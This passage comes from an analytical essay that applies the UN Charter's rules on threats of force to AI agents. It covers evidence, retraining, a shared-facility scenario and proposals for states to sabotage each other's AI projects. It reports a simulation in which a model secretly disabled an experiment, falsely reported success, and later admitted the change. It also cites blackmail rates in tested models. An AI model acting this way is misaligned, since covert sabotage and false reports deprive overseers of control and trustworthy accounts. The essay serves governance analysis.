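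A broad exemption for deterrence could also reappear, since owners will want agents that can discourage theft and sabotage. Hammond and colleagues note that commitments can be used to make threats or to defend against them, as when a government refuses to negotiate with terrorists. These two uses are easier to tell apart than aggression and deterrence among states, because an agent that commits never to pay extortionists does not threaten anyone with harm. A ban could allow that commitment, and let agents report or block an attack, while still forbidding them to threaten revenge.

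The last cause is that the strongest states both enforce the rule and break it. Developers are in a similar position. Only they can retrain their models, but a developer whose agents win business by bullying has a reason not to. Governments that want AI for military planning may demand exemptions for their own systems, and the United States and China, which have the leading AI companies, can also veto action by the Security Council. All four causes are likely to apply to agents that work for rival governments, but the last may not apply to agents that deal with each other in a marketplace, because its owner may have no stake in who wins.

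### What is different about agents?

Investigators can often see what an AI agent did and what it wrote while deciding to do it, whereas states keep their war plans secret. LawAI, an organisation that studies law and AI, treats the models' written reasoning as evidence of something like *mens rea*, the guilty mind that criminal law often requires, in a commentary on Anthropic's experiments. It does not assume that the models have real intentions or experiences.

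That reasoning is useful, but Lynch and colleagues treat it with caution because it may not reflect what produced an action. Some developers also do not show it to outsiders. Records of commands and files are better evidence. In one of the team's simulations, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment it was supposed to run. It secretly replaced a file so that the experiment would do nothing, then reported success. When the project leader asked whether the experiment had used the approved files, the model admitted the change. It interfered secretly in 11 of 20 runs of the simulation. The altered file would have revealed the sabotage even if the model had lied, whereas a government that denies making a threat can keep investigators away from its records.

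Developers can also retrain a model, which nobody can do to a state. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of retraining Claude Sonnet 4, using tests of misbehaviour that included blackmail. Training on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted a similar temptation reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. A much smaller set of conversations, in which users faced ethical dilemmas and the assistant advised them, worked equally well and gave better results on a wider audit of the model's behaviour.

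Training directly on cases like the test did not improve results on that wider audit. A developer that only trained its agents to avoid a list of forbidden threats might get agents that pass the test and coerce others in ways the list does not mention. It would probably do better to teach them why coercion is wrong. Developers also have to want the change. According to *From 8B to Frontier*, blackmail rates without safety instructions rose from 72 to 99 per cent across four DeepSeek models.

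AI agents act much faster than governments. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, American shares lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes while automated traders reacted to one another. Threats between agents could escalate as quickly, before a human authority had time to meet. Automated enforcement could keep up, but it would also make mistakes. In 2003, according to Hammond and colleagues, an American missile-defence system shot down a British plane, killing both people on board, after its operators had a minute to intervene but trusted the system. A safer automatic response to a suspected threat would be to pause both agents, as exchanges halt trading, and leave any penalty to a person.

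Finally, some agents operate under an authority they cannot veto, such as the owner of a marketplace or data centre, who can suspend them. The owner could also require each agent to have a permanent identifier, so that one suspended for extortion could not return under a new name. *Research priorities for preventing threats* asks whether a system could check that an agent is not being extorted before letting it transfer money. Such a check would resemble the rule that voids treaties signed under threat, but the owner could block the payment without waiting for a frightened victim to complain.

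This authority extends only as far as the owner's control. Anyone can run an openly released model on their own machines, and agents that communicate across the internet may not share a host. A cloud company that ran its own agents alongside its customers' agents would be in much the same position as a permanent member of the Security Council.

The third premise is therefore true of only some agents. The Charter's record is a good reason to doubt a worldwide ban that relies on governments to restrain their own agents. It is a much weaker reason to doubt a ban in a marketplace with a neutral owner and full records, because hardly any of the conditions that weakened the Charter need exist there.

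### Two agents in one computing facility

The Charter's tests can still help with the harder problem of deciding which messages to ban. Suppose Agent A and Agent B work for rival drug companies and share a computing facility, whose operator has assigned each agent 1,000 processors. The Charter doesn't say what its legal terms would mean in this setting, so the equivalents below are inferences.

| Under the Charter | In the facility |
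|---|---|
| Territory | The processors and data assigned to each agent |
| Force | Destroying, corrupting or disabling another agent's work |
| Armed attack | Serious sabotage |
| Self-defence | The least harmful step that will stop the sabotage |
| Security Council | The operator, who can suspend either agent |

Agent A writes to Agent B, "Give me 200 of your processors by noon, or I will corrupt your results." This is an explicit compellent threat, and it is unlawful because B's refusal to give up its processors does not justify force. It would be unlawful even if B had promised A the processors, since one agent may not use sabotage to make another keep a promise. A could complain to the operator instead.

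Next, A promises to retaliate: "If you sabotage my work, I will respond." The condition is acceptable because serious sabotage is the equivalent of an armed attack. Whether the threat is lawful depends on the response A has in mind. A may threaten to cut B's connection to A's files until the sabotage stops, because that does no more than defence requires. A threat to erase all of B's research would be excessive. A threat to corrupt B's results after the sabotage is over would also be unlawful, because it would punish B without stopping any sabotage.

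The operator's presence narrows this right further. Unlike the Security Council, the operator may be able to stop an attack within a second of an alarm. If so, A will rarely need to do more than raise the alarm, and the only deterrent threat it needs is "If you sabotage my work, I will report you." Limiting A to reporting would also prevent accidental conflict, because A might otherwise mistake a failing disk for sabotage and retaliate against an innocent B.

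A silent build-up is the hardest of the three to judge. Suppose A rents another 3,000 processors without saying why. The extra capacity alone is not a threat, just as a large army alone is not, and A may simply have more work to do. But suppose A also collects tools for breaking into B's files and runs practice attacks where B can see them, all during a dispute over who may use the facility next month. This activity is unusual and suspiciously timed, B is the obvious target, and B has good reason to fear for its data. Under the tests that lawyers applied to Russia's forces around Ukraine, A would be making an implicit threat.

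If A hides the tools from B, it puts no pressure on B and so makes no threat, although it may be preparing an attack. A ban on threats would therefore not cover the more dangerous of the two build-ups. The operator would need a second rule that forbids agents from holding such tools at all, and could search the facility for violations.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project

Governments may soon threaten one another over AI development. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that each great power would sabotage a rival's AI project before it produced a system powerful enough to let the rival dominate everyone else or to escape the rival's control. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, and want governments to keep it stable.

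Their proposal includes a series of increasingly severe actions. A state would begin with espionage, then secretly spoil the training of a rival's model. If that failed, it could openly attack data centres and their power supplies, first by hacking and then with missiles, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. They want each side's readiness to attack to be "common knowledge". They reject a voluntary halt to AI development partly because, they write, "Without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged."

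Their prediction that states will behave this way is not itself a threat, but a government that adopted the policy would be making one. The three authors do not examine whether that threat would breach Article 2(4). Under the Charter's general rules, the answer depends first on which step of the ladder the government threatens to take.

Espionage is not force, so the ban does not cover threats to spy. Bombing a data centre is clearly force. Many governments and lawyers also treat a cyberattack as force if it does as much damage as a conventional weapon would, which could cover an attack that burned out a data centre's chips or blacked out a city. Corrupting a model during training probably isn't force, because it destroys nothing physical, though it may violate the separate rule against intervening in another state's affairs.

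For the steps that do involve force, the threat amounts to "If you continue this project, we will attack it." Training an AI model is not an armed attack, however alarming the model, so the threat would fail the symmetry rule and breach Article 2(4) unless the Security Council authorised force. The Council could in principle call such a project a threat to the peace, but the United States and China, the most likely targets, could each veto the resolution.

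A government could answer that it was acting in anticipatory self-defence, because a rival with vastly superior AI might disarm it before it could respond. That would be a serious argument if the rival had built such a system and was about to attack with it, but it is much weaker while the rival is still training the model, perhaps years from success and with unknown intentions. The UN General Assembly condemned even Israel's threats against nuclear installations, and a data centre is further from being a weapon than a reactor that could make plutonium.

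The law of self-defence is harder to apply to the danger of losing control of an AI system, because it deals with attacks rather than accidents. If an escaped system might kill people everywhere, other states would still have a strong moral reason to stop the project. A government might decide to break the law to do so, for the kind of reason Kavka gave in defence of nuclear deterrence.

Parts of the proposal also use threats to compel rivals to act. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang write that the threat of attack gives states "leverage to demand transparency measures from rivals, such as inspection". A demand to admit inspectors or be bombed is an ultimatum, and it would be among the hardest parts of the policy to defend. A government also could not plausibly say that it was threatening nobody in particular, because very few countries could build such a system. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang advise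 putting data centres far from cities, which would save lives in an attack but would not provide a legal ground for one.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats a similar regime as a possible default, and notes that the mere threat of sabotage might lead countries to police themselves. The regime would be stable only if each side could see what the other was building and sabotage it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if better security made projects very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which the paper considers dangerously unstable. Governments would then be relying entirely on the kind of threat that most clearly violates the Charter.

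A lawful version would rest on consent. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang themselves suggest inspections and "joint off-switches", which would let several states stop a project together. If the United States and China agreed by treaty that either could shut down a data centre that broke set limits, doing so would not be an attack, and warning of it would not be a threat of force. But each government would have to accept the switch before it knew whose project would be stopped.
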